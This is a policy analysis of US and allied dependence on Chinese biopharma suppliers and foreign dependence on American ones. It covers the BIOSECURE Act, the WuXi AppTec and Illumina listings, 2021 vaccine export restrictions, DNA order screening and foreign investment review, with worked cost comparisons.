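Counting suppliers can understate the risk of a shortage if they all depend on the same source. Suppose companies in Italy, India and the United States all make the same antibiotic ingredient, and each has an independent 10% chance of stopping in a given year. The chance that all three stop is only 0.1%. But if all three buy a starting chemical from one Chinese plant that also has a 10% chance of stopping, that chance is about 100 times as high. The US supply of generic medicines has a similar weakness. India makes many of the generics that Americans take, and its manufacturers import many of their ingredients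 from China.

Officials can't trace most of these supply links without the companies' help, and a company may know only its direct suppliers. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) recommends requiring public companies to disclose any single point of weakness in their supply chains that lies in a foreign country of concern. This would miss privately held start-ups. Published disclosures would also show a hostile government where cutting off supplies would do the most damage. Companies could avoid revealing this by reporting confidentially to one agency.

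### How much companies rely on China

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the American industry's trade association, surveyed 124 biopharma companies in 2024. According to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), 79% had at least one contract or product with a contract manufacturer based in China or Chinese-owned. More than two-thirds of the companies had fewer than 250 employees. Replacing a contractor that does preclinical or clinical work might take anywhere from six months to six years, according to 85% of respondents. For moving the manufacture of a drug already on sale, 52% gave a range of two to eight years.

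The 79% is a share of companies, not drugs, so a company that once bought a small batch of test material counts as much as one that can't make its only product without a Chinese factory. The companies estimated the switching times themselves, in a year when Congress was considering a law that would have made many of them switch.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has claimed that American firms would need "at least eight years" to replace the services of WuXi AppTec, one of the largest contractors serving American drug companies. But in BIO's survey, eight years was the top of the range for drugs already on sale. WuXi AppTec is still important. The commission reports that the company had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023, and that it makes essential ingredients for drugs against leukaemia, HIV and obesity.

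Newer evidence suggests that reliance has grown while alternatives have become harder to find. WuXi AppTec's revenue from American customers was 6.38 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, up 28.4% from a year earlier and about two-thirds of the company's total. In a 2026 survey by the research firm BioPlan Associates, 49% of respondents had difficulty finding a contract manufacturer with spare capacity for mammalian cell culture, up from 39% in 2024. This method uses living animal cells to produce antibodies and other complex medicines.

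Some work can move faster than BIO's survey implies. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on a list of Chinese military companies. Customers and suppliers cancelled contracts and moved programmes to competitors within weeks, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. The programmes may have been at an early stage, or the customers may already have had a second contractor ready. Moving a drug that patients already take is likely to be much harder.

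American companies also depend on China for new drugs to develop. Legal 500 puts the value of deals licensing Chinese-origin drugs to other companies at about $136 billion in 2025. Totals like this usually include payments that are due only if a drug succeeds, so much less money has probably changed hands. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that Western drug companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in Chinese biotechs. Licensing can also deepen dependence on Chinese manufacturers, because a Chinese contractor often already makes the licensed drug.

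None of these figures gives China's share of the drug ingredients used in the United States or Europe. European companies also buy Chinese ingredients and license Chinese drugs, but a survey of American companies provides little evidence of how exposed European ones are. Ingredient figures may measure weight, value or the number of approved factories, so they aren't always comparable. China's share will probably look larger by weight than by value, because cheap antibiotics weigh far more per dollar than new cancer drugs. Customs figures can also understate the dependence, since they count a tablet from India as Indian even if its active ingredient is Chinese.

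### The BIOSECURE Act as passed

A version of the act that Congress considered in 2024 named five companies, including WuXi AppTec and the sequencing company BGI. The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025) reports that Congress dropped that version after Representative Jim McGovern intervened to protect jobs in his Massachusetts district linked to one of the companies. President Trump signed a new version on 18 December 2025, as section 851 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. It names no companies and leaves the White House budget office to draw up the list.

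Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) describes how a company can get onto it:

- The Pentagon has put the company on its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, known as the 1260H list, and the budget office finds that the company has any involvement in biotechnology equipment or services.
- The budget office finds that a biotechnology company is under the direction or control of the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and poses a security risk. The risk has to come from ties to that country's military or security services, from giving its government biological data, or from collecting people's data without their informed consent.
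- The company is the parent, subsidiary or successor of a listed company and meets the second set of criteria itself.

A company facing listing under the second set of criteria gets notice and 90 days to object before the budget office publishes its name. It should also get the reasons, as far as national security allows. A company listed because of the Pentagon's list has no such right, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). Either kind of company can later ask the budget office to remove it, and the office has 90 days to respond.

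#### What the ban covers

Once the ban takes effect, federal agencies won't be able to buy a listed company's biotechnology equipment or services, or sign a contract with anyone who would use them to carry it out. Nobody will be able to spend federal grants or loans on them either. The ban covers sequencing machines and their software, laboratory services, data storage and advice. It also applies to research deals that the Defense Department makes through "other transaction" agreements. But a drug company will still be able to use a listed contractor for work that has nothing to do with its federal contracts or grants.

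Ropes & Gray reads the final text as applying to contractors who actually know that their work will require a listed company's products. This could discourage a company from tracing its suppliers, since it might then gain that knowledge. But Legal 500 warns that deliberate ignorance is no defence.

The Act exempts intelligence work, some health care overseas, and biological data that anyone can lawfully buy or obtain. Agencies can also buy medical supplies from a listed company in direct response to a declared public health emergency. That removes the American legal barrier during a pandemic, but a Chinese company could still refuse to sell, or its government could block the export. Outside these exemptions, an agency can get a waiver for up to a year, with one extension of 180 days.

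Earlier drafts of the BIOSECURE Act could have stopped Medicaid and Medicare Part B from paying for a company's drugs. Those programmes require manufacturers to have a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which the Act's contracting ban might prevent. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) explains that the final Act protects the payments if the ban is the only obstacle to the contract.

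#### Existing contracts and the official list

Contracts signed before the ban takes effect generally get five more years, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes contracts with companies already on the Pentagon's list when Trump signed the Act. Baker McKenzie, National Law Review and Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech* say it does not, whereas Ropes & Gray says all listed companies get the five years. The U.S. Senate's *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (2025), a stand-alone bill introduced a week before the Act became law, has no exception for those companies, but Congress passed a different text. The question matters most to laboratories that use sequencers from BGI and its affiliate MGI. These laboratories would be wise to plan for the stricter reading.

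The budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list of companies, and it did not appear to have done so by 4 December. It then has 180 days to issue guidance, after which procurement officials have a year to change the federal purchasing rules. The ban starts 60 or 90 days later, depending on how the company was listed. If every office takes all the time allowed, the ban will begin in August or September 2028, and protection for existing contracts will end in about June 2033. Arnold & Porter says the ban could start in 2027.

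A separate law restricts the Defense Department sooner. Since 30 June 2026, it has barred the department from contracting directly with companies on the 1260H list. From 30 June 2027, it will also bar contracts that include those companies' goods or services anywhere in the supply chain.

#### WuXi AppTec's case

WuXi AppTec sued three days after the Pentagon listed it, and on 7 August a federal judge blocked the listing. The Pentagon had justified the listing in one sentence alleging indirect state ownership and military ties. Its evidence included a supposed 5.32% stake linked to a state aviation company. As National Law Review explains, 5.32% was the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec, and the fund owned closer to 0.001% of the company.

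The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from its list in November but can add it again if it has better evidence. The budget office can also list the company on separate grounds, so its customers still don't know whether to leave. Some had already cancelled contracts by the time the court ruled. Giving companies on the Pentagon's list the same notice and chance to object as other companies would catch some errors before they lead to cancelled contracts.

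### Who pays to switch

The Act leaves companies that work for the government to pay much of the cost of switching suppliers. The stand-alone Senate bill authorised no additional money even to carry out the ban. A company that changes suppliers may have to pay for technology transfer, test batches and new regulatory approval. Changing research contractors during a clinical trial can also delay the trial or make its data less consistent.

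Suppose a start-up has a $2 million federal grant to develop an antiviral drug, and a Chinese company on the list of banned suppliers makes its test doses. Switching suppliers would cost $5 million and delay the trial by a year. If the start-up can find other investors, it will do better to give up the grant and keep the contractor. The government then loses a partner, and China's role in the project doesn't change. A company with a $500 million federal contract would readily pay the $5 million. The ban therefore works best on companies that badly need federal money, and may drive away the small ones that the government most needs to attract.

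A government could avoid this by paying part of the switching cost when a project matters to national security. If the antiviral is worth $20 million to the public, it is worth spending an extra $5 million to keep the start-up involved. An agency could also qualify one alternative manufacturer for several grantees, so that they don't each have to repeat the same inspections.

Lawyers advise companies to write contracts that let them leave if a supplier is listed and that specify who pays for the transfer to a new one. A small biotech may not get such terms, since manufacturers with full order books have little reason to agree. Publishing the list on time would help these companies more than a longer grace period would, because they could stop spending money to prepare for listings that never come.

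### Comparing the alternatives

To compare the costs of different policies, suppose the Chinese ingredient in the hypothetical antibiotic costs $20 million a year. An American maker would charge 50% more, and a maker in an allied country 25% more. Financing and storing a stockpile, and replacing what expires, would cost 10% of the stockpile's value each year.

| Policy | Extra cost | When it starts to help | Main weakness |
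|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the Chinese supplier and buy everything from the American maker | $10 million a year | After 24 months | It causes a shortage if it starts before the new maker is ready |
| Subsidise a new American factory | Perhaps $60 million to build | After several years | The factory may close when the subsidy ends |
| Stockpile 18 more months' supply | $30 million at first, then $3 million a year | As the stock builds up | The ingredient may expire |
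| Sign a long contract with the American maker for a quarter of the supply | $2.5 million a year | After 24 months | The maker has to trust the buyer's promise |
| Buy a quarter of the supply from the allied maker | $1.25 million a year | After 24 months | The ally may keep the ingredient in a crisis |

A ban costs the government little because companies and their customers pay for most of it. It can also change behaviour quickly, as WuXi AppTec's customers showed. But it doesn't create manufacturing capacity. If many companies have to leave Chinese contractors at once, they will compete for the same few alternatives, and the smallest may lose out.

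Subsidies can add capacity, though slowly. The commission wants the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw private investment into American biotechnology, including on a network of facilities where companies could learn to produce at larger scale. BIO also calls for more American manufacturing capacity in its November 2026 plan, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *BIO Releases Plan To Strengthen U.S. Biotechnology Leadership* (2026). A new factory still needs enough customers to survive after the subsidies end.

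Faster approval is a cheaper form of help. The Food and Drug Administration's PreCheck pilot gives selected new American factories earlier advice and a more predictable review. National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy* reports that the agency received more than 80 requests and chose seven participants in June 2026. Demand was strong, but seven factories won't replace much of China's capacity. Expanding the pilot would mostly require more reviewers and inspectors.

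A stockpile is the quickest protection for a drug that keeps well. It doesn't help a company that relies on a Chinese laboratory for research, because future research can't be stockpiled. Standby laboratories could take over some of that work if their staff already knew the methods.

Long purchase contracts and allied suppliers often work best together. Western, Korean, Japanese and Indian contractors are expanding, but Legal 500 notes that new commercial-scale plants take years to build and qualify. A guaranteed order could persuade a contractor to add a production line. An allied supplier doesn't have to manufacture abroad, since one of the seven PreCheck participants is the American arm of Japan's Kyowa Kirin. But an allied factory provides much less protection than it seems to if it buys its starting chemicals from China.

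Combining a second supplier with a modest stockpile can cost much less than replacing China completely. If the allied maker already provides a quarter of the antibiotic ingredient, six months of stock lasts eight months after the Chinese supply ends. If the allied maker then needs 12 months to expand to full production, nine months of stock is enough to cover the whole wait. The three extra months of stock cost $5 million to buy and $0.5 million a year to keep. Together with the allied maker's higher price, that comes to $1.75 million a year, compared with $10 million for buying everything from the American maker. (The buyer also has to pay once to qualify the allied maker.)

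### Would separation do more harm than good?

Cutting out Chinese suppliers altogether would probably raise the price of some drugs. Suppose the active ingredient accounts for 5% of the price of a new cancer drug and 40% of the price of a generic antibiotic. If both ingredients become 50% more expensive and the companies pass on the whole increase, the cancer drug's price rises by 2.5% and the antibiotic's by 20%. A generic manufacturer that can't raise its price may stop making the drug, causing the kind of shortage the policy was meant to prevent.

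Research could also slow down. WuXi AppTec combines drug discovery, testing and manufacturing at a cost that Western contractors generally can't match, and splitting the work among several companies takes money and coordination. American companies could also lose access to promising Chinese drugs if investment is restricted. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed rules that would bar many American investments in Chinese biotechnology but leave licensing deals legal. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) gives deadlines of 7 December for comments and 13 March 2027 for final rules.

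According to *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026), some investors have already paused or redesigned planned partnerships in response to the proposal and to export controls that China proposed a week before the Treasury acted. The advisory firm Arcstone Strategy Group examined 56 China-related licensing deals since January 2025 that involved at least $50 million in cash and equity. At least nine used structures that could come under scrutiny, so most large licensing deals might continue. The harm may be greater for young companies, because investors often take shares in them or set up joint ventures at a stage when a licence would be less attractive.

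A partner at the law firm Freshfields says American restrictions would give European companies an advantage in the competition for Chinese drugs. According to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*, the Treasury itself accepts that restrictions could damage national security if they create serious public health risks or harm American businesses. "We cannot restrict our way to success," said John Crowley, who leads BIO and has himself warned about China's rise in biotechnology.

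Supporters of restrictions reply that low prices don't show how valuable a supplier is if it might be unavailable in a crisis. The commission imagines China developing a cancer cure and withholding it from Americans during a confrontation over Taiwan. It acknowledges that this is fiction, but argues that China plans to dominate the market and then use its control as leverage. It would accept "more expensive alternatives" to avoid that. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar argues that American money shouldn't build up China's industry while laboratories at home stand empty.

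A cut-off would also hurt China. WuXi AppTec could lose about two-thirds of its revenue if it stopped serving Americans, so it has a strong reason to keep supplying them. But the Chinese government might make that decision instead, and in a war it might accept the loss.

How much to spend therefore depends largely on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose an 18-month shortage of the antibiotic would do $200 million of harm. Spending $1.75 million a year on the second supplier and extra stock is worthwhile if the annual chance of a cut-off is above about 0.9%. Spending $10 million a year to buy everything from the American maker is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5%, and even then the cheaper plan would be better if it worked equally well. Nobody can estimate the real probability precisely, but officials can justify a second supplier for an essential drug even if they think a crisis is unlikely.

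The same reasoning gives early research a lower priority. If a Chinese contractor stopped testing new molecules, some future drugs would arrive late, but no patient would lose a medicine they already take. There may be other reasons to restrict such work. The commission says WuXi AppTec has transferred American intellectual property to the Chinese government, which a second supplier wouldn't prevent. A government with evidence of theft or misuse of data should act against the company involved, but that evidence wouldn't justify banning every Chinese laboratory.

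## When foreign buyers depend on domestic suppliers

Hospitals and laboratories in many countries use American DNA sequencers, and each machine needs a steady supply of chemicals from its manufacturer. Other foreign buyers order synthetic DNA from American companies or rely on vaccines made with American materials. If the U.S. government stopped these exports, all of these buyers would face shortages like those American patients would face if China withheld an antibiotic ingredient.

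### Leverage, emergencies and retaliation

A government whose companies supply other countries may be tempted to threaten a cut-off during an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. The threat might work once, but it also gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. Suppose a foreign hospital network could keep a second supplier for $2 million a year, and losing its American supplier would cost it $50 million. The second supplier is worth paying for if the network thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 4% a year. A threat could raise its estimate from 1% to more than 4%. Every other foreign buyer also has reason to raise its estimate, so American companies can lose sales even in countries that had no part in the dispute.

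In an emergency, a vaccine maker may be unable to fill all its contracts at home and abroad. It would then have to break at least one, no matter who decides which. Voters expect their government to protect them first, especially if their taxes paid for the factory. But a foreign health service that relied on its contract may have no other supplier, and an outbreak that continues abroad can spread back.

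When a company sells abroad, other governments can also punish it for what its own government does. Under the earlier cost-benefit rule, this adds to the loss the company risks by working closely with American agencies. Immunity from American lawsuits doesn't prevent this loss, because a foreign government imposes it.

### Illumina in China

Illumina, based in San Diego, is the world's leading maker of DNA sequencers. On 4 February 2025, China's commerce ministry put it on the country's unreliable entity list, just after the United States imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods. According to Liao's *China Adds US Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina to Unreliable Entity List*, the ministry accused Illumina of cutting ties with Chinese companies and discriminating against them. Yicai Global's *Illumina is on China's Unreliable Entity List* (2025) explains that officials can restrict a listed company's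 trade and investment in China and bar its staff from entering. According to that article's full headline, Illumina had lobbied Congress on biosecurity legislation, which may have been another reason to choose it.

A month later China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers. The Straits Times' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese genomics companies* reports that the ban came minutes after a further 10% American tariff took effect. Illumina had no control over either tariff.

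An analyst at the investment bank Stifel pointed out that the ban didn't seem to cover chemicals or services, which made up most of Illumina's Chinese revenue (TipRanks' *Illumina doesn't seem to be blocked from offering services in China*). Chinese laboratories needed those chemicals to use the Illumina machines they already owned, so a wider ban would have hurt Chinese patients and researchers too. The analyst estimated that losing a full year of instrument sales would cost Illumina $34 million.

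The table uses figures from Illumina's annual report on edgar.tools. Greater China includes Taiwan and Hong Kong.

| Year | Revenue from Greater China | Share of Illumina's total | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $384 million | 8.5% | |
| 2024 | $308 million | 7.0% | −20% |
| 2025 | $243 million | 5.6% | −21% |

The $65 million fall in 2025 was almost twice the analyst's estimate. According to Illumina's filing, as quoted by PolicyRisk, the fall affected all products and services and was "primarily due to" the listing. Some customers may have bought less even of what was still available to them, because they no longer trusted the supply.

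But Illumina's revenue there had fallen by $76 million in 2024, before the listing. Fierce Biotech's *Illumina sales flat in Q3 amid China headwinds* links the earlier decline to competition from two Chinese companies, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech. If revenue had kept falling by 20% a year, it would have been about $247 million in 2025, $4 million more than it actually was. One year is a weak basis for a forecast, and sales might have recovered without the listing. Still, retaliation may have cost Illumina much less than $65 million.

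Investors expected the Chinese companies to gain. Shares in both jumped after the ban, according to Fierce Biotech's *China bans sales of Illumina DNA sequencers as Trump escalates global tariffs*. The BGI group grew in China partly because of better technology and partly because of government policy, according to 杜 and 張, two academics in Shanghai, in *華大何德何能被美方接二連三追殺？*. They cite MGI's 2023 claim that its largest system could read a human genome for under $100 when running at scale. If that claim is roughly right, Illumina would have faced strong competition in China even without the ban.

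China lifted its ban on Illumina on 10 November 2025, after a trade truce with the United States. Illumina remained on the list, so its Chinese customers still need government approval to buy instruments (Illumina, 2025). *China lifts Illumina ban, clears Pacbio's Sequel II CNDx* (Chu, 2025) reports that China also cleared a sequencer from PacBio, another American company. China was apparently willing to punish one American supplier while admitting others.

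Lifting the ban doesn't seem to have brought back the lost business. According to Illumina's *ILMN Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), second-quarter revenue grew by 6.5% after adjusting for currency and acquisitions, or by 8.1% excluding Greater China. If Greater China's share of revenue was still near 5.6%, sales there fell by about another fifth, a similar rate to before and during the ban.

Illumina could withstand this because most of its customers are outside China. Illumina (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.13 billion, up 4.2% from a year earlier, while still on the list. A company that earned 40% of its revenue in China would have much more to fear and might avoid any work with American agencies that Beijing could notice.

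The risk of retaliation rose again on October 28th 2026, when the United States banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and their affiliate Shenzhen BGI Technology, accusing them of helping the Chinese authorities use forced labour in Xinjiang. BGI Group and MGI deny this and say their American business is small. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response, according to the state-run Global Times' *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms* (2026). Illumina is an obvious target because it is already on China's blacklist and competes directly with these companies.

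### The vaccine restrictions of 2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States used the Defense Production Act to put its own vaccine makers' orders first, so foreign manufacturers had to wait for items such as filters and the plastic bags in which cells grow. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo, though the United States never formally banned exports of vaccine materials. His company was the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, and much of its output was meant for poorer countries.

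American officials replied that suppliers were free to export once they had filled the priority orders. That was legally correct, but it did little to help a factory that needed filters immediately. Later that month the administration promised to send materials to India, and in June it removed the priority for three vaccines that Americans weren't yet using. Worldwide demand for these materials was also far above normal, so there would have been some delays even without the American priority orders.

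As infections surged in the spring of 2021, India withheld most vaccine exports until the autumn, much as Poonawalla had accused the United States of withholding supplies from him. UNICEF said in May that COVAX, the programme supplying vaccines to poorer countries, would be 140 million doses short by the end of that month. Bangladesh had ordered 30 million doses from the Serum Institute but received only 7 million before deliveries stopped. Bangladesh suspended first injections and turned to Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer.

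The Indian government could hardly have shipped millions of vaccine doses abroad while its own hospitals were running out of oxygen. But the Serum Institute still faced some of the consequences, including a legal notice from its partner AstraZeneca over late deliveries.

From the end of January 2021, the European Union required companies to get permission to export vaccines. It approved nearly every request, but in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. The shipment was a tiny share of Europe's exports, but it showed foreign buyers that a signed contract might not guarantee delivery. Later in 2021, Australia reached an agreement with Moderna to make mRNA vaccines in Melbourne.

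In April 2021, African governments set a goal of making 60% of the vaccines used on the continent by 2040, up from about 1%. They may miss the target. They had other reasons for setting it, including jobs, but the export restrictions gave them a strong argument for paying more for local supply. An exporting country can therefore lose customers for decades because of a shortage of a few months.

### Screening DNA orders from abroad

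Foreign customers are harder for a DNA synthesis company to check than domestic ones. Its staff may not know whether a laboratory is real, and the laboratory's paperwork may be in a language none of them read. The company could require a letter from the laboratory's safety officer, proof of the delivery address and a description of the project. This would stop some dangerous orders but might also send customers to a supplier that doesn't require these documents.

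Suppose light checks catch 60% of the foreign buyers who mean harm, and half of those caught then get the same DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. Light checks would then prevent 30% of the attempts. If strict checks catch 90% and half of those caught still find another supplier, strict checks would prevent 45%.

Strict checks may also drive away legitimate customers, whose money helps unscreened suppliers grow and become easier to find. If 70% of the buyers who are caught can then get the DNA elsewhere, strict checks prevent only 27% of the attempts, slightly fewer than light checks do. Strict checks prevent more attempts than light ones only if that share is below two-thirds. These figures are invented, but they show that strict checks can be better even if they lose the company some business.

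No one knows how many customers leave. Suppliers keep orders confidential, and a buyer whose order is refused has no reason to say where he went next. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders, has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is the industry's own estimate of how much DNA companies could make, and it does not show where refused customers go.

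Domestic suppliers are a weak point too. In a 2023 test, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. An attacker who could fool a domestic company that screens orders wouldn't need to find a foreign one that doesn't. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at the Livermore workshop disagreed about how well DNA screening works.

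A supplier can reduce the trade-off by applying strict checks only to orders for worrying sequences. A Brazilian laboratory that orders a yeast gene should get its DNA as quickly as an American one. The supplier should ask for more information from any customer, foreign or domestic, who orders part of a dangerous virus. Suppliers could also share a list of foreign institutions that have already passed a full check, so that a good laboratory wouldn't have to repeat it with each company.

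Exports of benchtop synthesizers need particular care because the seller may never see what a customer makes once the machine is abroad. Sherwood Randall recommends identity checks on buyers and built-in controls that block dangerous sequences. The controls would need regular updates, and the contract should specify what happens to the machine if its owner refuses the updates.

### Foreign owners of domestic suppliers

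A foreign buyer worried about supply can also buy the supplier. In 2013 BGI bought Complete Genomics, a Californian sequencing company, for an announced price of about $118 million. 杜 and 張 describe the deal as an important step in building BGI's sequencing technology. In 2022 Illumina agreed to pay Complete Genomics $325 million in a settlement of patent disputes, nearly three times what BGI had offered for the company.

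The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, had cleared the sale. CFIUS can examine foreign takeovers and recommend that the President block them. A 2018 law also lets it review some minority investments in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data, including genetic test results. Such an investment may fall under review if it gives the foreign investor a board seat or access to technical secrets, even if the investor doesn't gain control.

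In Britain, a buyer that wants more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including synthetic biology, generally has to notify the government first, even if the buyer is British. This is more predictable than waiting to see whether officials take an interest, but it adds paperwork to harmless deals.

Participants at the Livermore workshop worried that products developed with large amounts of American public and private money could benefit foreign actors, for instance through sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments. Buchanan and colleagues report that the participants proposed better protection of intellectual property and stronger defences against industrial espionage.

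A foreign fund that owns 5% of a vaccine company receives 5% of any dividends, and investment review generally allows such passive holdings. This seems reasonable because the fund's money may have helped develop the vaccine, and its profit doesn't reduce the doses available to Americans. The danger is much greater if an investor can see how the company makes its product or decide who receives it in a shortage. A government that pays for development can protect itself by including a first claim on emergency doses in the contract, which would bind the company regardless of who owned its shares.

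Sherwood Randall proposes a national security review of sensitive biotechnology transactions. This could help with deals that CFIUS usually doesn't cover, such as a licence that transfers a manufacturing method without any sale of shares. But a review takes time. A full CFIUS case can take 90 days, or 105 if it reaches the President. For a start-up with nine months of cash, 105 days is more than a third of the time it has left. Officials could offer a quick first answer on small investments from allied countries.

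### Choosing how to manage foreign reliance

#### Export licences with clear criteria

Published export licensing criteria would let a company tell its foreign customers in advance which products need a licence, what would lead to a refusal and how long a decision takes. The customers could then plan for refusals or delays. The criteria would also make it harder for officials to stop a shipment over an unrelated dispute.

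Export criteria work only if they last. The EU introduced vaccine export controls in January 2021 and added new grounds for refusal in March, including whether the destination country restricted its own exports. The change may have been fair, but it came after companies had signed their contracts. A government could promise not to apply new criteria to existing orders unless it declares an emergency, and could limit any emergency rule to 60 days.

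#### Supply guarantees for allies

Two governments could agree to keep supplying each other during a shortage, cutting domestic and foreign deliveries by the same percentage. If a factory normally makes 700,000 doses a week for its own country and 300,000 for an ally, and output falls by 20%, the ally would get 240,000. The ally would have less reason to build its own factory, and the home country would have a claim on the ally's products in return.

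India's experience suggests that a government may break such a promise if its own people are dying for lack of the product. Storing some of the supply in the ally's territory beforehand would make the promise more believable, since nobody could stop those doses at the border. The home government would have to accept that it might later need those doses and be unable to get them back.

#### Compensation for lost sales

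A company is more likely to help its government if it knows that foreign retaliation won't ruin it. It is also fair to compensate a company for sales it loses because of a policy it didn't choose.

Compensation would be difficult to calculate, as Illumina's case shows. The company could point to a loss of $65 million in 2025, while an official who assumed that the earlier decline would have continued might offer $4 million. Full compensation would also encourage companies to depend on risky markets, because taxpayers would cover the losses. A fund could instead pay half of a company's proven losses for two years, which would give the company time to find other customers.

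Compensation is easier to justify when officials ask a DNA supplier to refuse a particular order. The value of the sale is known, and a prompt payment would remove the supplier's financial reason to ship the DNA anyway.

#### Common screening standards

If all the main exporting countries required the same checks, a customer would gain little by switching to a foreign supplier. Sherwood Randall wants an international network of senior leaders to develop common standards for DNA screening and supply chains. CNAS's *Biopower* (2025) suggests setting broader biotechnology standards through existing partnerships such as NATO, AUKUS (Australia, Britain and the United States) and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia).

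Several participants at Livermore preferred to start with strong rules among capable, like-minded countries rather than weak rules that everyone would accept. A small group could act sooner, and its members could recognise each other's checks, so a customer approved in one country wouldn't have to be checked again in another. But such a group would leave out China, which has large DNA suppliers. An attacker turned away everywhere else could still try those suppliers, so the group would eventually need China to apply similar checks, even if the two sides agreed on little else.
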